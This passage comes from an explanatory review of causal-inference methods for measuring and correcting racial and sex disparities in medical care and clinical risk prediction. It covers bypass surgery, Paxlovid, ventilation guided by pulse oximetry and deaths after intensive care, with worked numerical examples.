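Gaps in care matter most in the stratum of patients for whom only bypass would have prevented a heart attack. Women in this stratum were 7.7 percentage points less likely than men to have the operation (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 11.2), and Black patients were 7.2 points less likely than others. The largest racial gap, 8.7 points, was among patients for whom neither procedure would have prevented a heart attack. Going without surgery made no difference to whether those patients had a heart attack, the outcome the study measured, though they may have missed other benefits.

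These results depend on two untestable assumptions. One is that the records contain every factor that influenced both the choice of procedure and the risk of a heart attack. Dropping insurance and neighbourhood deprivation from the models hardly changed the estimates, which is mildly reassuring. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the many other items in the records capture much of the same information.

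The other assumption is that, among patients with identical records, the outcome after one procedure is independent of the outcome after the other. This allows the two risks in the example to be multiplied. Earlier work on principal fairness assumed instead that treatment never makes a patient worse off, which is implausible when each procedure suits some patients better. But independence is also hard to believe. Some patients may be frail in ways the records omit, and they would tend to do badly after either procedure. The method would then put too many patients in the strata where only one procedure works, and too few in the strata where both work or neither does.

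Some of the strata look odd. "Neither works" was the largest of the four, which implies that more than a quarter of patients would have a heart attack within a year whichever procedure they had. That seems high, and doctors may have kept recording the heart attack that led to the procedure. Men for whom only bypass would work also had bypass less often than men for whom neither procedure would. Either doctors chose patients for bypass for reasons unrelated to this benefit, or the models did not identify the strata well.

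In a simulation with known strata, the method recovered the 20-point differences that the researchers had built in, but the simulated data satisfied the method's assumptions. Zhang and colleagues stress that the test measures the fairness of a whole system in retrospect. Doctors cannot see a patient's stratum when they decide, and patients and their families take part in the choice. The study excluded about half the patients in the hospital's database because their race was not recorded.

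### Using proxies when true health is unrecorded

Adjusting for an imperfect measure of health removes only part of the difference in health. Suppose group B is sicker than group A by one unit, and each unit of illness raises the chance of a diagnosis by 10 percentage points. Doctors diagnose equally ill patients at the same rate in both groups, so B's diagnosis rate is 10 points higher only because its patients are sicker. Suppose also that half the variation in a blood test within each group reflects illness and half is noise. A regression on the test result will estimate an increase of only 5 points per unit. Adjusting for the test will therefore explain half the gap, and the other 5 points will look like bias against A or in favour of B.

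Proximal causal inference deals with this by using a second imperfect measure, or proxy, to correct for the noise in the first. In the simplest case, let *X* and *Z* both equal true illness plus unrelated noise, and let *Y* be the diagnosis. Within a group,

effect of illness on diagnosis = Cov(*Y*, *Z*) / Cov(*X*, *Z*)

Cov stands for covariance, the extent to which two variables rise and fall together. The noise in *X* is unrelated to *Z*, so it drops out of the ratio. The formula returns the full 10 points per unit and leaves no false bias.

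In *Detecting clinician implicit biases in diagnoses using proximal causal inference*, Liu, Altman and Syrgkanis (2025) applied a version of this method to the UK Biobank, which holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers. They aimed to estimate a controlled direct effect, which is how much a patient's chance of a diagnosis would change if doctors saw a different protected attribute while the patient's true health stayed the same. They treated a nonzero effect as evidence of clinicians' implicit bias, meaning unconscious associations about social groups.

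The two sets of proxies have different roles. The first contains blood tests and blood pressure, which a doctor might use in making the diagnosis but which the attribute must not affect except through health. The second contains survey answers about pain, mood and sleep. The attribute may affect these directly, but they must not influence the doctor. Liu and colleagues first removed whatever the other social characteristics could predict from every variable. They then used the survey answers to work out how the test results should count towards the diagnosis. Finally, they built a version of the attribute, *V*, that is uncorrelated with the test results, so that small errors in the previous step would barely affect the answer. With *D* as the attribute and *h* as the weights on the test results *X*, the estimated bias is

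θ = E[(*Y* − *Xh*) *V*] / E[*D V*]

The method also assumes that health and the attribute have linear effects that add together, and that the test results reflect every relevant dimension of health. When the researchers built an effect of 0.5 into partly artificial data, the method returned 0.53 to 0.54. An ordinary regression on the proxies returned 1.10 in one version and 1.39 in the other.

Some of these assumptions can be tested, unlike those behind the bypass study. Liu and colleagues devised tests of whether the proxies behave as the method requires, and the full sets of proxies failed. They then used an algorithm to search for subsets that passed, and it found them for 34 of the 102 combinations of attribute and diagnosis. They recommend running this search on separate data, but their demonstration used the same data for the search and the estimates, so the confidence intervals are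 probably too narrow.

| Attribute | Diagnosis | Estimated effect θ |
|---|---|---|
| Female | Heart disease | −0.19 ± 0.06 |
| Asian | Osteoarthritis | −0.06 ± 0.03 |
| Low income | Depression | 0.03 ± 0.02 |
| Obese | Osteoarthritis | 0.09 ± 0.02 |
| Black | Chronic kidney disease | 0.14 ± 0.03 |

A negative number means that doctors diagnose the group less often than equally healthy people outside it. The result for women and heart disease agrees with earlier research, but its size is doubtful. If the estimate is read as a change in probability, it would be 19 percentage points, while only 10.7% of the whole biobank had the diagnosis. Removing a few highly influential patients also reduced the estimate considerably. These patients were more likely to have low incomes, be out of work because of disability and have depression.

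The kidney result is the reverse of what the researchers expected. When the biobank collected its data, many doctors used a race-adjusted equation for kidney function that is now known to have missed kidney disease in Black patients. That would be expected to lead to too few diagnoses, but the estimate implies too many. Liu and colleagues advise checking the proxies and how the diagnoses arose before interpreting such a conflict, and both are weak points here. The biobank took most of its measurements once, when people enrolled, so doctors may never have seen them. The diagnoses came from hospital records, which leave out primary care, so a group that uses hospitals more may appear overdiagnosed even if doctors treat everyone alike. The researchers present the estimates as a trial of the method, not as findings about British healthcare.

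### Bounds on unequal treatment

Where researchers have no suitable proxies, they can calculate the range of values that the data allow instead of a single number. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, did this for Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for covid-19. They asked what proportion of patients who would die without the drug were given it, and whether this proportion differed by race.

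Records from the period when the drug was available don't show which of the treated patients would have died without it. Records from before the drug existed show how often untreated patients with given characteristics died. Byun and colleagues assume that the risk of dying untreated stayed the same for patients with the same recorded characteristics, and that the characteristics of the patients who would die untreated did not change within each racial group. Both are strong assumptions for covid-19, because the virus and people's immunity to it were changing.

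Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of the treated patients could have survived anyway, so at least 40 of the 90 received the drug, and at most 50 did. The treatment rate among those who needed it lies between 44% and 56%, however the doctors chose. In general, if *t* is the proportion treated and *r* the proportion who would die untreated,

max(0, *t* + *r* − 1) / *r* ≤ treatment rate among those in need ≤ min(1, *t* / *r*)

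Byun and colleagues calculate these limits separately for patients with different recorded characteristics and then average them, which narrows the range. For Paxlovid, the range still ran from 0% to 100%, because deaths were rare and doctors treated more patients than would have died. Without a further assumption, the records could not show whether treatment was unequal.

The extra assumption limits how much doctors could have known beyond the records. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, let γ be the largest factor by which the chance of treatment can differ between those who would die untreated and those who would survive. If γ is 1, the doctors had no additional information about risk. The treatment rate among those in need then lies between

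*t* / (*r* + γ(1 − *r*)) and *t* / (*r* + (1 − *r*) / γ)

With 20% of patients treated, 1% at risk of death and γ = 1.11, the range is 18% to 22%.

The study used outpatients eligible for the drug from a national American database of 7.1 million confirmed covid-19 patients. The range for Black patients lay entirely below the range for white patients for γ up to 1.11, and entirely below the range for Asian patients for γ up to 1.21. When deaths are rare, the limits are roughly *t*/γ and *t* × γ, so two groups' ranges separate only if their treatment rates differ by a factor of more than γ². A threshold of 1.11 therefore implies that white patients were at least 1.2 times as likely as comparable Black patients to get the drug. The direction of this difference agrees with the bypass study and the vital signs in Boston.

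Whether 1.11 is a large allowance depends on what the records left out. Byun and colleagues found that diabetes, a known risk factor, changed the chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09 once they had accounted for everything else on record. They conclude that an unrecorded influence would have to be stronger than diabetes to explain the gaps. But diabetes hardly affected who got Paxlovid, so an influence could be stronger than diabetes and still be weak. One only slightly stronger, perhaps how ill a patient looked when asking for the drug, could account for the gap between Black and white patients. The gap between Black and Asian patients would require a considerably stronger one.

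## Can a model predict risk as if everyone received the same care?

Measuring how unequally a hospital treated its patients does not correct a model trained on their records. One remedy is to change what the model predicts. The models described so far predict risk under care as usual, meaning the mix of care that similar patients happened to get. Counterfactual risk is the probability of an outcome under a stated level of care, whatever care the patient actually received:

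risk under care as usual = P(outcome | features)

counterfactual risk = P(outcome | features, do(level of care))

In the two-group example, a severely ill patient in either group has a counterfactual risk of death of 20% with care and 40% without it. Under care as usual, the risk for such a patient in group B is 28%, because only 60% of them received care. A model that predicted the two counterfactual risks would give equally ill patients equal predictions, without the need to remove group membership from its inputs.

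van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, call these potential risks. They argue that a patient who is deciding about a treatment would ideally know both, since the difference between them is the effect of the treatment.

### Why the usual shortcuts fail

Developers often include the treatment as a feature, and users may then switch it on and off to compare the two risks. PREDICT, a model built on the primary care records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease and has a feature for blood pressure medication. Van Geloven and colleagues entered data for a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes the medication and has a systolic blood pressure of 120 mm Hg. Her predicted risk was 15%, and it fell to 11% when they changed only the medication entry to "no".

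The woman would not be safer without her tablets. People who take them have often been diagnosed with high blood pressure, which raises their risk, and the model does not include that diagnosis as a feature. This is confounding by indication, and it is not always so obvious. *Making predictions under interventions*, a case study of the same New Zealand cohort, compared several ways of calculating risk under an intervention and found that the ordinary approach often agreed with the causal ones. But developers must also do the causal analysis to find out whether the approaches agree for their own model.

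The comparison also fails if the model includes another feature that is a consequence of the treatment or habit. In a model fitted to the records of more than 17 million British adults, smokers had a lower risk of dying from covid-19 than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, so those features accounted for part of the harm of smoking. Because of this finding, France nearly left smokers out of its policies for shielding vulnerable people.

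Other developers fit the model only to patients who received the treatment, or only to those who did not. A review found 58 studies of models for patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

*Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that when doctors mostly treat high-risk patients, the untreated patients are healthier than the model's features suggest, so a model fitted to them underestimates the risk of going untreated. In group A, 13.75% of the patients without care died. A model fitted to those patients without severity as a feature would predict that rate for the whole group, but 25% of the group would die if nobody received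 care.

The remaining shortcut is to ignore treatment, as QRISK3 does for statins started later. The model then predicts risk under usual care. A high predicted risk does not show that more intensive treatment would help, because the model does not predict risk under that treatment.

### Stating the level of care

A counterfactual risk is only as clear as the level of care it refers to. Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-based decision making*, illustrate this with high-risk pregnancies. A model used at the start of labour could predict the risk of serious harm to mother or baby within 72 hours under any of these plans:

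- a caesarean section immediately
- a vaginal delivery, whatever happens during labour
- a vaginal delivery for the next hour, followed by care as usual
- a caesarean section as soon as the baby's heart rate becomes abnormal

Few doctors would insist on a vaginal delivery whatever happens. Choosing it for one hour and then reconsidering is closer to real practice, but the predicted risk then depends on how readily the original hospital performed caesareans later in labour, so it applies only to hospitals that perform them about as readily. The heart-rate plan avoids this dependence with a fixed rule that doctors operate if the heart rate stays below 110 beats a minute for three minutes or rises above 160.

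The stated care can also be a probability of treatment, as Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, describe. "The same care" for two groups then need not mean treating everybody. If P\* is the chosen probability of each level of care,

risk under the policy = Σ P(outcome | features, do(care)) × P\*(care | features)

Suppose group B received care as often as group A, in 90% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones. The risk of death would be 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22% for severe cases and 8.5% for mild ones. Group B's mortality would fall from 18.75% to 15.25%, the same as group A's.

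### Three assumptions

Nobody observes how a treated patient would have fared without treatment. Records can supply the answer only if three assumptions hold.

**Consistency** requires that patients recorded as receiving a given level of care had the outcomes that level of care would produce. This fails when one label covers different treatments. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (Tjandra, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drug whose dose varies between patients.

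Unequal care makes such hidden differences likely. Suppose group B's patients start treatment later than group A's, so treatment prevents a third of their deaths instead of half, but the records show only that both groups were treated. The estimated risk with care will be 16.7% in group B and 12.5% in group A, and an analyst may wrongly attribute the difference to biology. The assumption also fails if one patient's treatment changes another's outcome, as can happen when controlling one hospital patient's infection protects others from catching it.

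The assumption of **no unmeasured confounding** is that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, who received care is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. It fails for PREDICT's features because an earlier diagnosis of high blood pressure affects both medication and risk.

In *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2025) studied how much such omissions matter, using a question that randomised trials had already addressed. Some doctors give sepsis patients albumin, a blood protein, as well as the usual intravenous fluids. Pooled trials found no clear effect on deaths within 28 days (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.08).

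Among 18,421 patients in the MIMIC-IV intensive-care records, the 3,559 who received albumin were sicker. For example, 80% of them needed drugs to maintain their blood pressure, compared with 42% of the others. When the researchers adjusted for a full set of confounders, their estimates came close to the trial results. Leaving out laboratory results, or adjusting only for social and demographic characteristics, caused a sizeable bias, but leaving out the other drugs patients received made little difference.

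This agreement with the trial results is encouraging for intensive care, where staff measure patients closely. But the researchers knew those results in advance, and agreement on the average effect does not show that the predicted risk is right for each kind of patient. Tjandra and colleagues stress that records cannot rule out unmeasured confounders, and advise treating causal results from records as hypotheses. A randomised trial removes confounding at the outset, though many trials are small, exclude many kinds of patients and lose participants before the end.

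**Positivity** means that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving the stated level of care. A dataset of only ECMO patients doesn't meet this condition for estimating risk without ECMO. The pneumonia project would have had the same problem if its hospitals had sent every asthma patient to intensive care, because it would then have had no records of how these patients fare at home.

Luijken and colleagues point out that individual predictions require a stronger condition than an average treatment effect does, because every treatment option must be possible for patients with any combination of the model's features. Analysts can partly check this by fitting a model that predicts who receives treatment. If a well-built model predicts treatment almost perfectly, some patients had practically no chance of receiving the alternative. Poor predictions are less informative because the model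 may not capture how treatment was assigned.

### Standardisation

The simplest way to estimate counterfactual risk is the correction that the kidney-stone table used. For each group in the example,

risk under care *a* = Σ P(death | care *a*, severity) × P(severity)

The sum runs over severe and mild cases, which each make up half of both groups.

| Patients | Severe cases who died | Mild cases who died | All, as observed | All, standardised |
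|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, with care | 20% | 5% | 16.25% | 12.5% |
| Group A, without care | 40% | 10% | 13.75% | 25% |
| Group B, with care | 20% | 5% | 17.9% | 12.5% |
| Group B, without care | 40% | 10% | 19.2% | 25% |

Standardisation gives the treated and untreated patients the same mix of severity. Care then no longer appears to raise mortality in group A, and it halves mortality in both groups. The difference between the groups also disappears.

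A real model has too many features for a table. Boyer and colleagues write *X* for all the variables needed to control confounding and *X*\* for the features that the finished model will use:

risk under care *a* = E[ P(death | *X*, care *a*) | *X*\* ]

The procedure has three steps:

1. Fit a model of death to the patients who received care *a*, using *X*.
2. Use it to predict the risk of every patient, including those who received different care.
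3. Fit a second model to these predictions, using only *X*\*.

The distinction between *X* and *X*\* is useful when a hospital does not want race in its model. If race influenced treatment and is also associated with the outcome for other reasons, it is a confounder, and deleting it before training can bias the predictions. Coston and colleagues recommend using such variables in the first step, to correct for confounding, and leaving them out of the last, so that the finished model does not need a patient's race.

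### Inverse-probability weighting

Standardisation relies on a model of the outcome. Inverse-probability weighting relies instead on a model of who received care. Each patient who received care *a* counts more heavily the less likely such patients were to receive it. If *Y* is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for a survivor, and the indicator 1(care = *a*) is 1 for patients who received care *a* and 0 for everybody else,

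risk under care *a* = E[ 1(care = *a*) × *Y* / P(care = *a* | *X*) | *X*\* ]

Suppose each group in the example has 2,000 patients. The table estimates the risk without care.

| Patients without care | Number | Deaths | Chance of no care | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, severe | 100 | 40 | 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Group A, mild | 700 | 70 | 70% | 1.43 | 1,000 | 100 |
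| Group B, severe | 400 | 160 | 40% | 2.5 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Group B, mild | 900 | 90 | 90% | 1.11 | 1,000 | 100 |

Each group has 500 weighted deaths among 2,000 weighted patients, which again gives 25%. The same calculation for patients with care gives 250 weighted deaths, or 12.5%. To build a prediction model, an analyst fits an ordinary regression with these weights, using only *X*\*. Standard software can do this in one step once the weights have been calculated.

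Large weights make the results unstable. If the hospital had treated 99% of group A's severe cases, the 10 untreated patients would each count 100 times. One more death among them would raise the estimated risk for the whole group from 25% to 30%.

Undertreatment also leaves less evidence about how well treatment works in the undertreated group. Only 100 of group B's 1,000 mild cases received care, and 5 of them died. Two more deaths by chance would raise the estimated risk with care for mild cases from 5% to 7%. In group A, where 300 mild cases received care, two more deaths would raise the estimate only to 5.7%.

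### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation combines the two models and, like the targeted learning that Shi and colleagues used, needs only one of them to be correct. Let *m*(*X*) be the predicted risk of death under care *a*, and π(*X*) the estimated probability of receiving that care. Coston and colleagues calculate a corrected outcome for each patient:

corrected outcome = *m*(*X*) + [1(care = *a*) / π(*X*)] × (*Y* − *m*(*X*))

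For patients who received other care, the corrected outcome is the predicted risk. For patients who received care *a*, it is the predicted risk plus the prediction error multiplied by the patient's weight. The final model predicts the corrected outcome from *X*\*. Coston and colleagues fit the three models on separate parts of the data and rotate the parts, which limits overfitting.

Suppose an analyst estimates group A's risk without care using an outcome model that ignores severity and predicts 13.75% for everyone. If the model of care is correct, the weighted errors raise the average estimate to 40% for severe cases and lower it to 10% for mild ones, which gives 25% overall. If the outcome model is correct but the model of care ignores severity, the errors average zero and the estimate is still 25%. If both models ignore severity, the estimate stays at the uncorrected 13.75%.

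In practice, both models will be somewhat wrong. Coston and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting error. This limit depends on the product of the two models' errors, so the correction works well if one model is very accurate or both are fairly accurate. In the albumin study, doubly robust methods gave the narrowest confidence intervals, and flexible random-forest models came closer to the trial results than logistic regression did.

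### Care that changes over time

The example assumes a single decision about care, but patients may start or stop treatment at any visit. Suppose a doctor wants to know a patient's ten-year risk without statins. Many similar patients in the records will have started statins during their ten years of follow-up. Researchers call this treatment drop-in.

Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, explain why ordinary adjustment fails here. A cholesterol reading in the third year is a confounder for later treatment, because it affects whether the doctor prescribes statins next, and a mediator for earlier treatment, because earlier statins have lowered it. Adjusting for the reading hides part of the benefit of those earlier statins. Not adjusting for it treats the patients who never start statins as representative, although many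 went untreated because their cholesterol stayed low. The reading also cannot be a feature in the model, because it has not yet been taken when the doctor makes the prediction.

Their solution is a marginal structural model, which uses later readings only to calculate weights. A patient's weight is a product over visits:

weight = Π P(treatment at visit *k* | earlier treatment, first readings) / P(treatment at visit *k* | earlier treatment, all readings so far)

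A marginal structural model gives more weight to patients who stayed untreated despite worsening readings, because they represent similar patients who started treatment. In simulations with two visits, it did not underestimate the risk without treatment, unlike a model that ignored treatment, a model fitted to patients untreated at the start, and a model with initial treatment as a feature. Sperrin and colleagues applied the marginal structural model to statins and found that ignoring later prescriptions led to a significant underestimate of ten-year cardiovascular risk.

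Positivity is harder to satisfy when patients have to follow a plan for many years. If 20% of untreated patients start statins each year, only about 11% remain untreated after ten years, and those few have to represent everyone. Boyer and colleagues warn that so few patients may follow the plan that the estimate isn't feasible without further modelling assumptions.

Timing can also create bias. Doutreligne and colleagues lengthened the period after admission in which a patient could start albumin and still count as treated. Albumin then appeared markedly more effective because patients had to survive long enough to receive it, a problem called immortal time bias.

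Using the same model at successive visits can create a further problem. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, describe a patient whose systolic blood pressure falls from 140 to 130 mm Hg on medication. If a model takes the full effect of the medication from randomised trials, and the doctor enters both the medication and the new reading, the model counts the benefit twice. The researchers' simplest remedy is to keep using the pre-treatment reading of 140, which assumes that the patient's blood pressure would not otherwise have changed.

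The researchers tested their methods on the records of 4 million British patients and found a conflict between causal and predictive accuracy. People on medication are often at high risk, so a model that uses this association predicts risk well but misrepresents the medication's effect. A model with causal values for all the changeable risk factors had an average calibration error of about 0.5 percentage points. The error fell to 0.1 points when the researchers used an ordinary model for the patient's starting risk and causal values only for changes after the first visit. This compromise can estimate a patient's risk if they change treatment now, but the starting risk still reflects any unequal care they received earlier.

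### Which risk suits which decision

A doctor deciding whether to start a treatment needs to know the patient's risk without it. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) note in *Treatment Drop-in* that doctors who offer treatment to patients with high predicted risks implicitly assume that the model predicts this untreated risk. If that risk is low, the patient may not need treatment however well it works. The risk with treatment also matters, because a patient whose outlook is poor either way may prefer to avoid the burden of treatment. The difference between the two risks is not enough on its own, because two patients may benefit equally from an invasive procedure even though one of them has a good chance of recovering without it.

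Other decisions require a risk estimate that reflects the care patients actually receive. Van Geloven and colleagues (2020) give the example of patients waiting for a liver transplant. Livers are scarce, so a useful prediction is the risk of dying before one becomes available. Analysts who dropped patients from the data when they received a transplant overestimated how many died on the waiting list.

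People who will keep receiving poor care are in a similar position. The table shows what different users would need to know about severely ill patients in the two-group example.

| Purpose | Quantity needed | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a patient needs care | Risk without care | 40% | 40% |
| Tell a patient what to expect from care | Risk with care | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast deaths while care stays unequal | Risk under care as usual | 22% | 28% |
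| Decide where guaranteeing care would save most lives | Risk under care as usual minus risk with care | 2 points | 8 points |

Suppose a programme can guarantee care to 100 severely ill patients from either group. It would prevent about 2 deaths in group A, where 90 of the patients would have received care anyway, and about 8 in group B, where fewer would have. A model of the risk without care predicts 40% for all of these patients, so it cannot show where the programme would do more good. The adjustment removes the effect of undertreatment, the problem the programme is meant to address.

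Risk under care as usual identifies the right group in this example, but it would also be high for any patients who are likely to die whatever care they receive. Planners therefore need it alongside the risk with care, and they need to update it once the programme has changed the care patients receive.

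## Can the part of a group difference that runs through care be estimated and removed?

Besides predicting counterfactual risk, researchers can keep unequal care out of a model by using the recorded outcome and removing only the part of the difference between groups that arises unfairly. They isolate that part with path-specific effects, which are the parts of one variable's effect on another that run along chosen arrows of a causal graph. In real records, groups can differ in age, illness and care at once, so an analyst has to estimate what each path contributes before deciding which to remove.

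### Blocking every path at once

Kusner and colleagues proposed the earliest causal criterion, counterfactual fairness, in 2017. It requires a model to give a patient the same prediction the patient would have received as a member of another group, with background characteristics held fixed and everything that group membership affects allowed to change. Any path from group to prediction therefore violates the criterion, whether it runs through unequal care or through a disease that really is more common in one group.

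Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, applied the idea to clinical models and relaxed it. Their version requires equal predictions only when changing the patient's group would not change the outcome. For example, if a woman died in hospital and would also have died as a man, the model must predict the same risk for her and her male counterpart, but the predictions may differ if he would have lived.

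Nobody can observe the record a patient would have had if their race were different, so the researchers simulated it with a variational autoencoder. This is a neural network that summarises each record in hidden variables and learns to regenerate the record and the outcome from them. Changing the race while keeping the hidden variables fixed produces a simulated record for the same patient. The researchers then trained a prediction model with a penalty for making different predictions for the real and simulated records.

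They tested this on 129,633 adults admitted to hospital at Stanford. With race as the protected attribute, the corrected models predicted stays of a week or more almost as well as an ordinary model (AUROC of 0.843 to 0.845, against 0.851). For deaths in hospital, the AUROC fell from 0.893 to 0.800 under the strongest penalties. Without the penalty, changing a Black patient's race to any other lowered, on average, the predicted chance of a long stay. Even a modest penalty greatly reduced this difference.

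The result holds only inside the simulation. As Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge, an autoencoder can reproduce the records perfectly and still get the causes wrong, so a model that passes the test may be unfair to real patients. The method also doesn't show why the model predicted longer stays for Black patients. They may have been sicker, or the hospital may have treated them differently, and the penalty removes both differences.

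### The standard fairness model

To separate such explanations, Plečko and Bareinboim set out a general causal graph, the standard fairness model, in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022). It sorts the variables into four sets:

- the protected attribute *X*, such as race
- confounders *Z*, which are associated with the attribute but not caused by it, such as age
- mediators *W*, which the attribute may affect, such as chronic illness or care
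- the outcome *Y*, such as death

The attribute affects the outcome directly and through the mediators. The confounders affect both the mediators and the outcome. Analysts do not have to specify how the variables within each set affect one another, which makes the model practical for records with hundreds of variables. But they must assume that no unrecorded factor affects more than one set, except for whatever links the attribute with the confounders.

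Let A be the majority group and B the minority. Write *Y*(A, *W*(B)) for the outcome a patient would have if the direct arrow worked as it does for group A while the mediators kept the values they have in group B. The difference between the groups then has three parts:

direct effect = E[*Y*(A, *W*(B)) − *Y*(B, *W*(B)) | B]

indirect effect = E[*Y*(A, *W*(A)) − *Y*(A, *W*(B)) | B]

spurious effect = E[*Y* | A] − E[*Y*(A, *W*(A)) | B]

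They add up to the whole difference, E[*Y* | A] − E[*Y* | B]. If the outcome is death, a negative number for a path means that the path harms group B.

| Effect | Path | A possible clinical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | *X* → *Y* | Two patients have the same age and the same record, but staff respond more slowly to the one from group B |
| Indirect | *X* → *W* → *Y* | Group B's patients arrive with worse chronic illness, so more of them die |
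| Spurious | *X* and *Z* are associated, *Z* → *Y* | Group B's patients are younger, so fewer of them die |

Two of the averages in these formulas describe situations that never happened. Under the model's assumptions, ordinary data can supply them:

E[*Y*(A, *W*(B)) | B] = Σ P(death | A, *z*, *w*) × P(*z*, *w* | B)

E[*Y*(A, *W*(A)) | B] = Σ P(death | A, *z*) × P(*z* | B)

Both quantities come from standardisation, with group membership used in place of care. The first is the mortality group B would have if its patients fared as well as group A's patients with identical records. The second is the same except that patients are matched on the confounders alone.

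In the two-group example, severity is a confounder and care is the mediator. Group B's observed mortality is 18.75%. If group B's patients died at the same rates as group A's patients with the same severity and care, it would still be 18.75%, so the direct effect is zero. If they were matched on severity alone, it would fall to 15.25%, so the indirect effect is −3.5 points. Group A's observed mortality is also 15.25%, so the spurious effect is zero.

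### Deaths after intensive care in Australia and the United States

In *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025), Plečko, Secombe and colleagues applied this decomposition to almost 1.1 million intensive care admissions. The Australian data cover 1,035,890 patients in 181 hospitals from 2018 to 2024, of whom 38,736 were Indigenous. The American data are the MIMIC-IV records from Boston, with 34,204 white and 4,640 African-American patients. The confounders were age, sex and, in Australia only, the socioeconomic status of the patient's postcode. The mediators were chronic health, the diagnosis at admission, whether the admission was planned, and severity of illness.

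In the raw figures, Indigenous patients in Australia died in hospital more often than other patients (7.9% versus 7.5%), while African-American patients in Boston died less often than white patients (6.9% versus 7.7%). When the researchers separated the causal paths behind these differences, the two countries looked alike.

| Majority mortality minus minority mortality | Australia | United States |
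|---|---|---|
| Spurious effect | +1.8 points | +1.1 points |
| Indirect effect | −2.7 points | −1.3 points |
| Direct effect | +0.5 points | +1.0 points |
| Total | −0.4 points | +0.8 points |

The spurious effect favours minority patients mainly because they were younger, by 13.6 years on average in Australia and 6.3 years in Boston. The indirect effect harms them because they had worse chronic health and more of them arrived as emergencies or with medical conditions rather than for surgery, which carries a lower risk of death. In Australia they were also more severely ill than other patients of the same age.

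Surprisingly, the direct effect implies that a minority patient was more likely to survive than a majority patient with the same recorded characteristics. Plečko and colleagues doubt that biology explains this. The two minority populations share little recent ancestry, and the advantage appeared among medical admissions but not surgical ones. Unrecorded poverty would not explain it either, since it would probably raise minority mortality.

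They suggest instead that poor primary care changes who reaches intensive care. Suppose two groups each have 100 people with severe complications, which kill 20% of those admitted to intensive care, and 200 people with preventable complications, which kill 5% of those admitted. In the majority group, family doctors prevent 150 of the preventable cases, so intensive care admits 150 people and 22.5 of them die on average, a mortality of 15%. In the minority group, family doctors prevent none, so intensive care admits 300 people and 30 die on average, a mortality of 10%. The minority group has more deaths but a lower death rate among its patients. If the severity scores do not fully distinguish the two kinds of complication, minority status will appear to protect patients. Admission is a collider, since both illness and access to primary care affect it.

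Two further analyses support this explanation. Indigenous Australians were 2.8 times as likely as others to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 1.8 times as likely to enter for emergency surgery, but 14% less likely to enter for planned surgery. Across twelve combinations of age group and admission type, the direct effect tended to be more protective where Indigenous Australians' relative risk of admission was higher (correlation 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.68). Minority patients who survived were also more likely to return to intensive care. However, the researchers had no figures on how common each disease was, so some of the extra admissions may reflect more disease rather than worse primary care.

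The study does not isolate the effect of the care that patients received in intensive care, because none of its mediators measures that care. Any harm from worse treatment there is part of the direct effect, and the apparent benefit of being less ill than the scores suggest could hide it. Shi and colleagues found that staff at the same Boston hospital took fewer temperature readings from Black patients. If that difference led to deaths, this decomposition would not reveal it. Plečko and colleagues conclude that the disparities arise before patients enter intensive care, which fits their results, but a positive direct effect does not rule out unequal treatment afterwards. They themselves warn that the sign of an effect does not establish whether a group suffers discrimination.

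### From pulse-oximeter error to ventilation

An indirect effect that combines many mediators is too broad if only one of them is suspect. A pulse oximeter, a finger clip that uses light to estimate blood oxygen, tends to read too high in patients with dark skin, so a patient can have dangerously low oxygen and a reassuring reading. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked how much this error changes who receives invasive ventilation (a machine breathing for the patient through a tube) and for how long.

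They divided the mediators into two sets. *V* contains the oximeter reading, the accurate measurement from arterial blood, and the difference between them. *W* contains the other measurements after admission, such as laboratory results and breathing rate. The effect they wanted is the change in ventilation when Black patients keep their own values of *W* but have the oxygen readings of comparable white patients:

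effect through *V* = E[*Y*(Black)] − Σ E[*Y* | Black, *w*, *v*, *z*] × P(*v* | white, *w*, *z*) × P(*w* | Black, *z*) × P(*z*)

The data were 37,222 admissions from hospitals across the United States (the eICU database) and 4,897 from MIMIC-IV.

| Effect through oxygen readings, Black compared with white patients | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ventilation | −0.21 points (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 points (−0.56 to −0.36) |
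| Length of ventilation | +2.3 hours (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 hours (6.9 to 7.9) |

The effect on who was ventilated is tiny. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors relied on other information for that decision. Another possible reason is that the study included only patients with at least one arterial measurement, so their doctors had seen an accurate value. The error may matter more for patients without such a measurement.

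The longer ventilation is harder to interpret because *V* includes the patient's true oxygen level as well as the oximeter's error. If Black patients had lower true oxygen, perhaps because of untreated lung disease, longer ventilation may have been the right treatment, and this path would still include the extra time. In both datasets the effect was large where the oximeter read 90% to 95% and overstated the true level by 10 to 20 points, which is what device error would produce. But it was also large in some patients whose oxygen the device had understated.

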